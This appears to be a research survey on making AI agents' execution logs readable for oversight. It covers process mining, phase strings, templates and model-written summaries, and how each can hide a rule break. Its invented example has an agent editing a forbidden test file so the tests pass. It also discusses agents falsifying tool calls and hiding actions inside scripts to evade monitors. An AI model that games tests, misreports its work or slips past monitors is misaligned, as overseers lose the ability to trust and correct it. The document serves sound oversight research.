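The state machine gave better predictions on all eight datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on six. The researchers chose the prompt format using the retail dataset, so that result slightly favours their method. The perfect score on SWE-smith is odd, because the researchers also found that the next event in those runs is usually uncertain. The 300 events they tested were probably easy to predict.

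On the retail data, a prompt with the complete state machine gave 52.2% correct predictions, while a shorter prompt with only the likely next events and some common continuations gave 65.1%. The researchers think the full list of states and transitions buried the useful information. People may well have the same difficulty, so a note next to each line of a log may help them more than a diagram of the whole process.

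Whether a run fits the map did not help predict failure, scoring about 0.5, because failed runs follow much the same transitions as successful ones. The useful predictors were how often the agent visited each state and what happened there. On SWE-agent, a classifier that used only simple statistics, such as run length and the mix of events, scored 0.72, so the state machine improved prediction moderately.

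The researchers also built a monitor from two simple rules, one of them based on how much a run loops. On SWE-agent, it flagged failing runs after about a third of their events and reached an F1 score of 0.904. But 84.3% of the SWE-agent runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored higher, at 0.914. Ranking partial runs by risk at about that stage scored 0.66 on the scale used in the table's last column, which is too weak for judging a single run.

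One result suggests that a map can remain usable when the model changes. The customer-service runs came from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, a machine built from one model's runs could replay at least 96% of the events in another's. Which events can follow each other seems to depend more on the tools and the task than on the model. If that holds for newer models, an operator could keep an old map after a model update but would have to recount how often each transition occurs.

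### Maps of what each call depends on

One tool call can follow another without depending on it. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) tested how accurately a program can infer dependencies from call order, using simulated travel-planning conversations with 15,775 known dependencies between tool calls. Assuming that each call depends on the one before it gave an F1 score of 0.711. A directly-follows measure that kept only frequent pairs scored almost the same, at 0.712.

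Their own rule links two calls only if the later one uses a value that could only have come from the earlier one. About 93% of the links it found were real, and it found about 94% of the real ones. They use these links to turn repeated runs into fixed workflows. For a task that requests money through a payment app, the workflow needed 11 calls where the agent had made 34. It passed 15 of 21 tests on instances not used to build it. The failing instance needed a branch that had never occurred in the other runs, so the workflow stopped and asked for help.

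*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) maps how the tool calls in each run depend on one another. Some nodes represent tool calls, and others represent things the calls use or produce, such as files or numbers. The program extracts identifiers, paths and file names from each result and draws a link when a later call contains one of them. It also records weaker matches, such as shared search terms, as candidate links. A language model can then propose changes, which the program accepts only if they refer to existing nodes and respect the order of events. Exact, candidate and model-proposed links stay distinguishable, so a reader who doesn't want to rely on the model can use the exact links alone.

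This kind of map would avoid the false loop that appears when two runs read the same files in different orders. If the directory listing returned both file names, each read depends on the listing but not on the other read, so their order makes no difference. In the invented run, however, the exact links could miss the important connection between the edit to test_dates.py and the passing tests that followed, because a command that runs all the tests may not name any file.

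To join the maps of several runs, the system calculates how similar each pair of calls is:

S(κᵢ, κⱼ) = Σₘ wₘ sₘ(κᵢ, κⱼ)

Here κᵢ and κⱼ are short descriptions of two calls. Each sₘ compares one feature on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the tool's name, its inputs and outputs, or the earlier data the call depends on. The weights wₘ add up to 1. Similar calls become one node, which records the runs that contain it and how often it occurs in each. Nodes that few runs share show where a run left the common path.

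Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on the three highest-scoring runs of an agent that analysed cancer data. In the best run, the agent loaded two datasets, filtered them, combined them and ran the final analysis. The other two runs contained detours. The example is easy to follow, but three runs are too few to establish what is normal. To test the method, they marked 234 dependencies by hand in ten runs, but they have not yet reported its accuracy. They also say that the weights need proper tuning and that they haven't tested the system on very long runs.

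### Whether long runs have a common process

The calculator and the database agent repeated small tasks. An agent that spends hours on open-ended work may never repeat a sequence of steps, so a map of its runs may show no common process. The main evidence against this objection is that *Automata from Agent Traces* reduced the runs in all 12 datasets to machines with only 7 to 43 states.

The machine's small size proves less than it seems to, because the number of states is always the number of event types plus one. An agent that called its tools at random would also produce a small machine, though one with many more transitions. The researchers also chose the event types. For SWE-agent, they sorted 175 different commands into seven categories, and without that step the machine would have been much larger.

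Measuring how predictable the next event is gives better evidence. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. On SWE-agent, knowing the previous event reduced the uncertainty about the next one from 2.16 bits to 1.06 bits. The reductions on three datasets ranged from 51% to 68%, and looking further back usually helped much less.

Some of this regularity may come from the format of the logs. If an agent picks one of four tools at random and the log records a reply after every call, half of the events are replies and the uncertainty about the next event is two bits. Knowing the previous event reduces this to one bit, because a reply always follows a call, even though the agent chooses at random. The SWE-smith logs also contain a reply after each tool call, and the researchers attribute some of the rejected sequences to turn-taking rules. An analysis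 of tool calls alone would show how much of the order comes from the agent.

The objection is mostly right about complete runs. The researchers found that most of their test runs had an overall order of events that never occurred in the runs used to build the machine. Those runs still fitted because the machine checks only one transition at a time. Runs therefore mostly share short stretches of behaviour, such as an edit followed by a test, and a map of these can't show whether a whole run took a sensible course.

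The 12 datasets cover software repair, web browsing, computer and phone use, customer service and a few other structured tasks. SWE-agent runs averaged 87 steps, and WebArena runs about eight. The paper's claims apply only to agents with structured tool calls. According to the paper, the method will probably work less well for agents that have many more possible actions or behave less regularly.

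*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) analysed 347 runs from outside benchmarks, in which an agent did programming, web searches, document writing and data analysis for users over eight days. Each step was labelled as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. Although the tasks varied, the runs shared a pattern at this level, with steps of the same kind often coming in a row. After an executing step, the next step was another executing step 68% of the time and a verifying step only 2.1% of the time. But the runs averaged only 8.7 steps, and the agent's model itself decided which steps counted as planning.

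None of these studies examined runs with thousands of tool calls, so it is unclear how well a map would work for them. An operator may be able to avoid the problem by using a smaller case than the whole run. If an agent makes 40 separate attempts to fix bugs in one long run, each attempt can be its own trace, and the operator can compare the attempts with one another. According to the table of sample sizes, 40 attempts are enough to see a behaviour that occurs in 10% of them, but not one that occurs in 1%. The operator would need more than the table suggests, because attempts within one run aren't independent. An agent that gets a test to pass by editing the test may well try the same thing again, and the later attempts would then make the first one look normal.

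## Who writes the sentences in a readable log?

A phase string such as L₅PVLPV₃ is short, but only someone who knows the code can read it. Most people would rather read sentences. A program can produce them by filling in fixed templates from the log, a second language model can describe the log, or the agent can describe its own work. The choice matters most for events like 11 and 12 of the invented run, in which the agent edits the test file and the tests then pass:

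| Writer | What a reader has to trust | Possible sentence for events 11 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The log and the rules | "Edited test_dates.py; tests run, all passed." |
| Second model | The log and the model's reading of it | "Updated the tests to match the corrected behaviour." |
| The agent | The agent | "All tests now pass." |

The second model's sentence sounds the most informative, but it states a purpose for the edit that isn't in any tool call or result. With a different prompt, the same model might have written that the agent changed the test to make it pass. The template can't introduce a wrong purpose because it doesn't include one.

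### Filling in templates

A template is a sentence with gaps. For each kind of step, a developer writes a sentence such as "Edited {file}; tests run, {number} failed", and a program fills the gaps from the step's events. For the eight entries that the hand-written patterns produced, a few templates give this text:

1. Listed the project directory, searched for "parse_date", and read dates.py and test_dates.py.
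2. Ran the tests: 1 failed.
3. Edited dates.py; tests run, 1 failed.
4. Read dates.py.
5. Edited dates.py; tests run, 1 failed.
6. Edited test_dates.py.
7. Ran the tests: all passed.
8. Submitted the work.

Anyone who knows what a software test is can follow this in well under half a minute, and a reader who remembers the instruction will notice the problem at line 6. But it is dull. Lines 3 and 5 are identical, the forbidden edit gets no more emphasis than the directory listing, and nothing explains why the agent went back to dates.py.

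More rules can fix some of this. A program can compare each line with earlier ones and add "again" or "still". It can also merge repetitions, turning the SWE-agent run's 183 failed edits into "Tried to edit the same file 183 times; every attempt failed." The most useful rule for the invented run would detect a change in a test result and name the last edit before it: "The tests passed for the first time after an edit to test_dates.py." That sentence describes the run's turning point about as well as a person could, using only a result, a file name and the order of events.

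A program that fills in templates can justify "then", "after" and "again" from the order of events, but it can't justify explanatory terms such as "because" or "in order to". Verbs can also overstate what happened. "Edited" describes a tool call, while "fixed" and "verified" are judgements about it. A template that began with "Fixed" would use that word for the forbidden edit too.

Templates also need data in a form that a program can read. If a test tool returns the number of failures as a separate field, the program only has to copy it. If the tool returns a page of text, someone has to write a rule that finds the number, and each test tool may need its own rule. For shell commands without a template, the program can print the command itself, which is hard to read but leaves nothing out. A language model could help developers write the templates, since people can check them before they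 are used.

### Text that a program writes for a model

Process-mining software already turns logs into text by rule, though mainly for a language model to read. In *Abstractions, Scenarios, and Prompt Definitions for Process Mining with LLMs*, Berti, Schuster and van der Aalst (2023) added this function to pm4py, an open-source process-mining library, because whole event logs were too long for GPT-4 to take in at once.

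For a directly-follows graph, pm4py writes one line per arrow, with the two activities, the number of times the second followed the first, and the typical delay. Another function lists each distinct sequence of activities, with the number of cases that followed it and how long those cases took. A third lists the parts of a Petri net. The user adds a question and sends everything to the language model.

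These lines also come from templates, but they are awkward to read. In a log of Italian traffic fines, for example, the delay between notifying a driver and adding a penalty appears as 5184000.0, presumably in seconds, which is 60 days.

Berti and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four public logs covering traffic fines, travel expenses, sepsis treatment and medical training. They wrote criteria for a good answer to each question and judged the answers themselves. GPT-4 described all four processes well, even from the directly-follows graph alone. It also answered questions about anomalies well for the fines and expenses logs, identifying, for example, expense claims that were rejected several times before approval. Its answers about anomalies in the two medical logs fell short. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 lacked enough knowledge of medical processes and had difficulty with their loose structure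 and the large number of events per case. Agents' logs often have the same loose structure and far more events.

The good results are also partly due to the names of the activities. A model can infer much more from "Send Fine" than from "edit". GPT-4 may also have read about these well-known logs during training. Newer models would probably do better, but they too can fill gaps with knowledge of how such work usually goes. In debugging, the tests usually pass because the last fix worked, so a model that sees only "edit, test, edit, test, submit" is likely to say that this happened in the invented run.

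A second way of using the model reduces this risk by having it propose an explanation and write a database query to test it. The user runs the query on the complete log and returns the result, and the model keeps, refines or drops the explanation. For the invented run, a model might propose that the second fix to dates.py made the tests pass. A query for the last edit before the first passing test would return test_dates.py and refute that explanation.

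### How much of the log a model needs

Van Oerle, Bemthuis and Bukhsh (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction*, studied how a language model's explanations get worse as it receives less of the log. They used five simulated logs of a workshop that schedules jobs on machines, each with 244,384 to 345,520 events. From each log they took the first 10 events, then larger portions up to 100,000, then the whole log. They derived a Petri net from each portion and asked Llama 3.3 70B to describe the process, identify bottlenecks and suggest improvements.

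A separate language-model instance then scored each explanation from 1 to 10 for completeness, bottlenecks and improvements, using the Petri net of the whole log as a reference. The researchers generated five explanations for each log and size. Averaged over the five logs, their detailed results are:

| Events used | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 |
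| 100,000 | 7.9 |
| Whole log | 8.0 |

Van Oerle and colleagues conclude that 1,000 events, less than half a percent of each log, are a reasonable compromise when cost or speed matters. The scores are weak evidence for this, because a language model generated them and the researchers have yet to compare them with human ratings. An average job in these logs has about 242 events, so 100 events can't cover even one typical job. Explanations based on 100 events still scored 6.3, close to the scoring guide's range for explanations with only minor omissions. Either the process is very repetitive or the judging model scored text highly for being plausible. The researchers use the scores to compare input sizes, not to measure whether the explanations are true.

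Even if the scores are right, they concern the typical course of a process. A small sample can be enough to show this, but an overseer needs to know about particular events. A model could explain the first ten events of the invented run perfectly without mentioning the forbidden edit. Keeping only the beginning of a log is an especially bad way to shorten an agent's run, because the agent may break a rule only after its permitted attempts have failed. The eight template lines would be a safer input because they are short and include the edit.

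### When a model labels thoughts as well as actions

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Act·ONOMY, a codebook of categories for describing what agents do, with definitions and examples. It has ten top-level actions, such as planning, reasoning, executing and reflecting, which divide into 46 sub-actions and then 120 narrower categories, such as "recognize knowledge boundary". The researchers derived most of the categories from 565 sentences in 20 research papers, with a language model suggesting categories and six of the researchers reviewing every suggestion. The vocabulary therefore reflects how researchers write about agents more than what agents' logs contain.

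The accompanying tool divides a run into turns, each with an observation, a thought (the agent's recorded reasoning) and an action. A language model selects revealing passages from the thoughts and actions and labels each one at all three levels. When a passage is unclear, the model checks a library of similar cases that people have already decided. The tool then counts the labels, groups the turns into sessions and writes a summary of each session. Readers can see the quotation behind every label.

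The summaries are much easier to follow than a phase string. Gao and colleagues compare two SWE-agent runs. In the first, which solved its problem, the agent locates the bug, patches it, verifies the fix and submits, with one session for each step. In the second, which did not, the agent starts with a search and hits two dead ends, then finds the right file, patches it and submits. A string of L's and P's would not show that two of the searches had led nowhere.

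In the second run, the agent wrote that it would be prudent to test its change, noted that it couldn't run a Django server, and submitted anyway. Among 32 other SWE-agent runs, the tool found that the agent admitted such a limit and then submitted in four of the 16 failed runs and one of the 16 successful ones. A rule based only on tool calls can detect that the agent submitted without testing, but not that it knew a test was needed.

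Including thoughts makes the summary depend partly on the agent's own account. In the same run, the tool applied the label "conclude success from evidence" to the agent's statement that its changes had been successfully applied. An agent that records little of its reasoning will also seem to plan and reflect less than one that records a lot, even if they make identical tool calls.

The researchers checked the labels by comparing people and models. This table gives the agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect:

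| Level of label | Two people (90 quotations) | Human and model (36 quotations) | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Sub-action | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Narrowest category | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.65–0.68 |

Labels at the top level are fairly reliable. At the narrowest level, two people chose the same category for only 30% of the quotations, and each model matched the human label for about a third. The three models agreed with one another far more often than any of them agreed with a person, so an operator can't confirm a model's description by checking it against two more models' descriptions. The human samples are small and test single labels, not the session summaries, which combine many labels in free wording. Gao and colleagues advise anyone deciding whether to release an agent to treat the run itself as the primary evidence.

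Shu and colleagues keep TraceProbe's rule-based labels separate from any that a language model assigns. The model can add finer tags, such as whether the agent was testing a hypothesis or looking for a root cause, but the main findings don't use these tags because a different model or prompt could change them. A readable log could make the same separation by printing a model's comment below the template line in a different typeface.

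Some developers already use model-written summaries to train agents. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to work for many hours without stopping. After each training run, the language model Qwen-3.8-Max divided the run into phases and summarised what the agent did in each and the result. It then judged whether each phase contained something exceptionally valuable, such as fixing an important hidden bug. The agent earned 1 point for passing all the tests and an extra 0.5 if a phase in the second half of the run met this standard. Adding the bonus to a basic version of the training raised the score on a set of very hard programming problems from 22.7 to 24.6.

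The gain suggests that the summaries contained some useful information, but it doesn't measure their accuracy. If the summarising model reads the agent's commentary, training can also reward commentary that makes ordinary work sound valuable. The same kind of summary would then be a poor way to check that agent.

### A tree built from the agent's reasons

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace for reviewing long research runs. The workspace shows each run as a tree, with the researcher's question at the root and one node for each agent turn. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and a reader can open a branch to see the reason. In a study with 14 researchers, the runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items.

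The agent works in cycles of five phases: explore, direct, analyse, experiment and reflect. The program that runs the agent starts each phase with its own prompt, so turns don't have to be sorted into phases afterwards. This makes it easy to label phases in work such as research, where the labelling rules for software repair don't apply. But the label records only which phase the program prompted, and the agent may do something else during that turn.

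The prompts also tell the agent to write a section headed "Decision" in a fixed format. It lists what the agent focused on, what it deferred and what it ruled out, with reasons. For the analysis phase, the prompt insists on the "Focused on" line because this line links the turn to its sources in the tree. The deferred and ruled-out branches correspond closely to the other lines. The parts of a run in Atlas therefore have very different origins:

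| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Research question | The researcher |
| Order of turns and their phases | The program that runs the agent |
| Output of an experiment | The code that the agent wrote and ran |
| Link from an experiment to a hypothesis | The hypothesis that the agent names in its tool call |
| Link from an analysis to its sources | The agent's "Focused on" line |
| Deferred and ruled-out directions, with reasons | The agent's notes on its decisions |

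Readers of the tree can't see how the prompts influence these notes. When the agent chooses a direction, it is prompted to list two or three deferred options unless only one path is plausible, and in the reflection phase it is prompted to list two or three more. The study's runs averaged 22.2 deferred options and 6.2 ruled-out ones. Some of the deferred options may have been serious alternatives, but others may exist only because the agent was prompted to list them.

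A more serious gap is that an agent can list only the choices it recognises. Suh and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had discovered by accident that an agent's experiment used a fixed sample of 20 instead of 2,000. An agent that doesn't notice such a mistake can't report it as a decision. The notes can also contradict the agent's actions. If the agent in the invented run wrote "Ruled out: changing the tests" and then changed them, a tree built from its notes would show a closed branch where the violation happened.

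Readers can still use Atlas to catch a misleading summary. One participant concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then found in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. A single case can't establish an error rate for summaries, but it suggests that a failure is harder to overlook when each turn has its own entry, even if the agent writes much of the text.

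To study how an agent's recorded reasoning can go wrong, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, compared thoughts, actions and results in 120 runs of three programming agents, labelling about 14,000 pairs. The label "misinterpretation" covers cases such as a failed test followed by the thought that the bug was fixed. Thoughts that didn't match the next action were rare but strongly linked to failure or higher cost. A description based on an agent's reasoning may therefore be least accurate for the runs that most need review.

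### The agent's words in a mechanical record

A log that leaves out the agent's reasoning and final summary can still contain the agent's words. Suppose the agent in the invented run commits its work with the message "Fix date parsing and correct outdated test". A template that prints commit messages would put the agent's excuse for the forbidden edit into a log that is supposed to be independent of the agent. A comment in the edited code could do the same if the template shows part of the change.

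File names and plan entries can also mislead. If the agent writes a script called verify_fix.py, the line "Ran verify_fix.py: no errors" sounds like evidence of a successful check even if the script checks nothing. TraceProbe has an action type for plan updates and stores a summary of the plan with each one. If the agent marks "run the full test suite" as done, the log correctly records a plan update, but readers need a test event to confirm that the agent ran the tests.

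Tool results can contain the agent's words too. A script prints "All checks passed" if the agent wrote that line into it. In event 12 of the invented run, the test result is genuine, but the agent had just rewritten one of the tests. How far the agent composes each kind of input should decide how a template uses it:

| Input, from least to most dependent on the agent | The agent's influence | Use in a template |
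|---|---|---|
| Time, duration and name of the tool | It decides when to call which tool | Print as fact |
| Results from files, tests and services it hasn't changed | It chooses what to look at | Print as fact |
| Arguments that the software carries out, such as a path or command | It writes them, but they determine what happens | Print as fact |
| Results from tests and scripts it has written or changed | It can determine what they report | Print with a warning |
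| Commit messages, code comments, names of new files, plan entries | It can write almost anything | Put in quotation marks or omit |
| Recorded reasoning and final summary | It can write anything | Keep out of the template |

Commands rank above the results of the agent's own scripts because the software carries out commands as written. If an edit call names dates.py, the software changes dates.py, whereas the agent can write a script that reports a check that never took place. The ranking assumes that the agent can't alter the log, and operators have to make sure of this because METR found that agents falsified some tool calls.

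A program can add most of the warnings by rule. It already has a record of which files the agent has created or edited, so line 7 of the template text could read "Ran the tests: all passed (the agent edited test_dates.py earlier in this run)." This only works if the program can identify which test files a command used, which may require the test tool to list them. For a commit, the program can get the names of the changed files from the version-control system and print them before the message: "Committed changes to dates.py and test_dates.py. Agent's message: 'Fix date parsing'." A reader can then see that the message leaves out the change to the tests.

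## What does a shortened log leave out?

Every way of shortening a log can turn different logs into the same short version, so readers can't reconstruct the original from it. The loss may be small. For example, the template line "Edited dates.py; tests run, 1 failed" fits any edit to that file that left one test failing. A phase string fits a far wider range of runs, including both runs that follow the instructions and runs that break them.

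### How many logs share one phase string

Liu and colleagues' rules shorten the invented run to L₅PVLPV₃, with the forbidden edit inside V₃. The ending looks as if the agent had carefully checked its second fix three times. The rules would also produce V₃ for an agent that ran the tests, read the test file and ran the tests again.

A simple count shows how ambiguous the string is. If each label can stand for four different actions, the 12 labelled events could be any of 4¹² sequences, or about 16.8 million. The rules also allow a more exact count for the kinds of event in this run:

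| Label | Events it can stand for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| L before the first code change | list; search; read either file; run the tests; edit test_dates.py | 6 |
| P | edit dates.py | 1 |
| L after the first code change | list; search; read dates.py | 3 |
| V | run the tests; read or edit test_dates.py | 3 |

The string has five early L's, two P's, one later L and four V's, so 6⁵ × 1² × 3 × 3⁴ = 1,889,568 sequences shorten to it. Only 150,000 of them contain no edit to the test file. A sensible agent would never produce most of these sequences, so the counts don't give the probability of a violation, but a reader can't rule one out from the string.

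The count also leaves out general actions, which have no letter. The published algorithm doesn't list rm, a command that deletes files, or curl, which can send data to a server. Unless the researchers' map gives these commands a phase of their own, an agent could delete a directory or upload a file between any two actions that have letters without changing the string.

### What process mining can measure and prove

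Fitness and precision compare a model with a log, so a model of a shortened log can score perfectly on both even if the shortening removed the forbidden edit. A more direct way to measure the loss is to count the logs that share the same short version. If those logs are all equally likely, the base-2 logarithm of the count is the loss in bits. For the invented run's phase string, the loss is 24 bits using the rough count and about 21 using the exact count.

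Researchers also use entropy to decide what to remove from a log. *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs by Filtering Out Chaotic Activities* (2017) concerns activities that can occur almost anywhere and so tangle the process map. An activity's entropy, H(a, L), is high if many different activities come directly before or after it. One version of the filter removes the activity with the highest entropy. Another removes the activity whose absence leaves the lowest total for the log:

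H(L) = Σ H(a, L), summed over all activities a in L

When the labels in the invented run include file names, the first version would delete all four test runs, because their neighbouring events vary the most. The reader would then miss that the tests passed only after event 11. The second version would delete the two events that read dates.py.

Both versions keep the forbidden edit at first, but only because it occurs once. With one event before it and one after, its entropy is zero, so it looks perfectly predictable. The paper treats this sensitivity to infrequent activities as a problem and corrects it with Laplace smoothing, which adds a small count for every possible neighbour. Smoothing makes rare activities look less predictable and so more likely to be removed. This helps someone who wants a clear map, but an overseer may need to see those rare activities.

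Analysts often simplify a process model after discovering it, which leaves them without an event log at the same level of detail. *Synchronizing Process Model and Event Abstraction for Grounded Process Intelligence (Extended Version)* (Benzin, Park and Rinderle-Ma, 2025) describes a way to shorten the log to match. It proves that, under certain conditions, a model discovered from the shortened log is equivalent to the simplified model. It doesn't prove that anyone can recover the original log, and its example shows how much detail can be lost.

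In the example, an adviser helps clients sell companies. The method combines two checks on the buyer into "audit buyer" and three contacts with the client into "attend client", giving six pairs of one check and one contact. The check comes first in three pairs, the contact comes first in one, and two have no fixed order. Three of six meets the threshold of one half, so the simplified model puts "audit buyer" before "attend client", although the adviser always notifies the client before checking any documents.

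The log has 46 cases, one of which ends in a rejected proposal. In that case, the adviser checked the buyer's website and notified the client, but neither event appears in the shortened log, because a case in the simplified model can contain either these steps or a rejection, but not both. The other 45 cases become identical after the first stage. The method then swaps neighbouring steps in 30 of them so that the log contains every order the simplified model allows. Benzin and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps make timestamps incorrect and recommend marking any replacement times as artificial.

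A log with rearranged events may be suitable for simulating a typical process, but not for establishing what an agent did. The proof would rarely apply to a coding agent, because one of its conditions excludes every loop except a single repeated activity. An agent that alternates between editing and testing breaks that condition. Another condition excludes many ordinary sequences, and the adviser's process itself breaks it.

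### Four kinds of loss

Phase strings omit each action's target and result. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, on a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the agent edited the code, looked at it again and ran a script that showed the bug was still there, so it made another edit. These steps become PLVP, but the string would be the same if the script had passed and the agent had then improved its fix. In another run, an agent changed a file called transform.py, saw tests fail twice and restored the original file. The rules turn this into PV₂P, using P for both the change and its reversal.

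The graph underlying the string still contains these details. Liu and colleagues' program checks whether the last action before a return to an earlier phase failed, to distinguish mistakes from ordinary revisiting. A phase string could include the same information by marking each failed action, which would add one character per failure.

Merging repeated actions into one node also hides information. On average, merging shrank the graphs in Jyu and colleagues' collection by 9.6% for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 28.2% for SWE-agent with Devstral Small. In a run on a problem from Astropy, an astronomy library, one node stands for a command that the agent used in three steps, first to reproduce the fault and later to check the fix. A reader who doesn't open the node can't tell whether the result changed between those steps.

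Merging can also mislabel events if each node has only one phase, as in Graphectory's original definition. If a node takes the phase of its first occurrence, the string for the invented run becomes L₅PL₂PLVL. All four test runs then count as localisation, and the forbidden edit is the only event that counts as validation.

Frequency thresholds remove rare behaviour altogether. In *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*, Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026) mined eight years of records from the open-source project Commitizen to design AI agents for its team. They divided 21,488 events among eight roles and drew a directly-follows graph for each. The graphs leave out activities and arrows that fall below about 2% of the role's events, with a minimum threshold of one. The remaining activities define the new agent's responsibilities.

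This is a reasonable way to find a role's usual work, but it would be dangerous for checking an agent. In a log of 5,000 tool calls, a 2% threshold would be 100, so an agent could edit test files 99 times without any of the edits appearing. The invented run is too short to show this problem. Since 2% of 13 events is less than one, the minimum applies and nothing disappears.

Including file names in event types makes this problem worse, although it helps in most of the other methods. Suppose an agent makes 120 test edits in a log of 5,000 calls. If they all count as one event type, "edit test file", they pass the threshold. If each file has its own type and the edits are spread evenly over 40 files, each type occurs only three times, so all the edits fall below the threshold and are dropped.

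The fourth loss happens before anyone shortens the log. An agent can write a script that performs many actions, and the log records the whole run as one event. Graphectory splits bundled shell commands but doesn't separate the actions inside a script.

Suppose the agent in the invented run had written a script, run_fixes.py, after event 5. The script tries both fixes, runs the tests after each, edits test_dates.py when they still fail, and runs the tests again. The log would then have eight events instead of 13, and the phase string would be L₅PV, because creating the script counts as patching and running it counts as validation. SWE-agent's instructions call for this order of work, so the run whose log omits the most would look like good practice.

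### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to link every line of the shortened log to its raw events, as Jyu and colleagues' viewer does for each node. Benzin and colleagues suggest that each new step store the original events it replaces, in an attribute called "concrete". This attribute would not have preserved the two missing events in the rejected proposal, because the method created no step to hold them. A program should also check that every raw event belongs to exactly one line.

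The same check would find gaps in other rules. Bala and colleagues assign commits (saved sets of code changes) to tasks by the first word of each commit message, such as "fix" or "docs". This works for only 1,721 of the 2,765 commits because the other messages don't follow the expected format. A log organised by task would leave out more than a third of the commits unless it had a line for unassigned ones.

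Links keep the evidence available, but readers need a reason to open them. In L₅PVLPV₃, the final V₃ is probably where a reader would be least likely to look for a violation. Links also can't recover anything the raw log never contained, such as what the agent assumed or chose not to do.

Rules that always show certain events work better here. The phase string can use any set of letters, so an operator could add T for an edit to a test file. The invented run then becomes L₅PVLPVTV, which is one character longer. The number of sequences that share the string falls from about 1.9 million to 75,000, none of which contains any other edit to the test file. This recovers only about a fifth of the bits that the original string lost, but the operator can now answer the question that matters most for this instruction. Total loss is therefore a poor measure of whether a shortened log is good enough.

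Such rules must be narrow, because readers soon stop noticing an event that appears in every run. SWE-agent's standard instructions tell it to write a test that reproduces the bug, so a rule that shows all test edits would apply to most normal runs. A better rule shows only edits to tests that existed when the run began. A rule for deletions can show each deleted file that the agent didn't create and only count the rest. For outside communication, the program can list each destination once, with the number of contacts and the amount of data sent. These rules have to run before any merging or threshold, which may remove the events they are meant to show.

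A rule also has to recognise the event. This table compares links with two versions of the rule for existing tests, one that reads tool calls and one that compares the files before and after each call:

| What the agent does | Links alone | Rule that reads tool calls | Rule that compares files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the test with its editing tool | Visible if the reader opens the event | Shown | Shown |
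| Edits the test with a shell command | Visible if the reader opens the event | Shown if the rule knows the command | Shown |
| Edits the test with a script it wrote | Visible if the reader also reads the script | Missed | Shown |
| Edits the test with a script it downloaded | Missed unless the log includes the script | Missed | Shown |
| Runs a script that edits the test, runs it and restores it | Visible if the reader also reads the script | Missed | Missed |

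Comparing files is the best of the three for catching test edits, and it works however the agent makes the change. The software that runs the agent has to do the comparison, because the tool call doesn't contain the necessary information. To catch the last case, the software would have to record every file change while a script runs, or make the existing tests read-only. It also needs a separate record of network connections to catch outgoing messages, because a script can send data without changing any file. An operator can test the rules by adding a test edit, a deletion and an outgoing message to copies of old logs, including some made inside scripts, and checking that each appears in the shortened version.

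The remaining remedy is to offer several levels of detail. Benzin and colleagues describe a bank that simplifies a model of its trading process twice, from 28 elements to 12, and their method is meant to provide a matching log at each level. For the invented run, a reader could start with the phase string, open a phase to see template sentences, and open a sentence to see the raw events. The first view stays short, but the reader has to choose what to open when the least information is visible. A warning from a lower level should therefore appear on every level above it. In the invented run, V₃ could carry the note "includes an edit to an existing test".

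A viewer's settings can also leave events out. Jyu and colleagues' viewer can hide commands that carry little information, and its overview of many runs can hide rare transitions or whole phases. These settings reduce clutter, but a reader who forgets that one is on may conclude that a hidden event never happened. A viewer should show how many events are hidden, and no setting should be able to hide an event that a rule has marked as always visible.

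## How can departures from the instructions be found in a log?

Conformance checking compares the log with a written standard, so it can find a broken instruction without relying on the agent's own account. The standard may be a set of separate rules, which allow everything they don't mention, or a model of the whole procedure, in which case any step outside the model counts as a deviation. The usual alternatives are to inspect the finished work or have a language model judge the run. *MANTRA* (2026), which presents a method for generating compliance tests, notes that the finished work can't show whether the agent followed the right procedure, and that a language model's verdicts vary.

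### Rules about what must and must not happen

Process-mining researchers call separate rules of this kind declarative. They often write them in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every point in the trace", and F means "now or at some later point". Two rules for the invented run are:

G ¬edit(test file)

G (edit(dates.py) → F test)

The invented run breaks the first rule once, at event 11. The second rule requires a test run at some point after every edit of dates.py. The agent edited that file in events 6 and 9 and ran the tests in events 7 and 10, so the rule holds for both edits. The report should also give the number of edits checked, because the second rule also holds if the agent never edits dates.py.

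The second rule requires less than it seems to. The test run in event 12 alone would have satisfied it for both edits, and a failed test counts as much as a passed one. A stricter rule could require the tests to pass after the last edit of dates.py and before any change to a test file. The invented run breaks this stricter rule, because the tests still failed in event 10 and passed only after event 11. The program needs test results as well as file names to check it.

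The two kinds of rule also differ in when a program can tell whether the agent has broken them. It can detect a forbidden edit as soon as the agent proposes it, but it can't decide that a required test is missing until the run ends, because the agent might still run one. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same rules during the run and at its end. Its software checks each proposed tool call against the rules it can already decide and leaves the rest for the end.

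They tried this with seven models on artificial tasks that required 2 to 50 tool calls. In the milder version, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. Compliance improved for five of the seven models. A harsher version, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, gave the worst results for four models because an agent can't correct its mistake once its run has ended. The log should still include blocked calls, since an attempt to edit a test is informative even if the file never changes.

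*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a similar system, ContrAgent, which turns rules about tool calls into state machines that track whether the agent has broken a rule. The same log always produces the same verdict, and each check is far faster than one done by a model.

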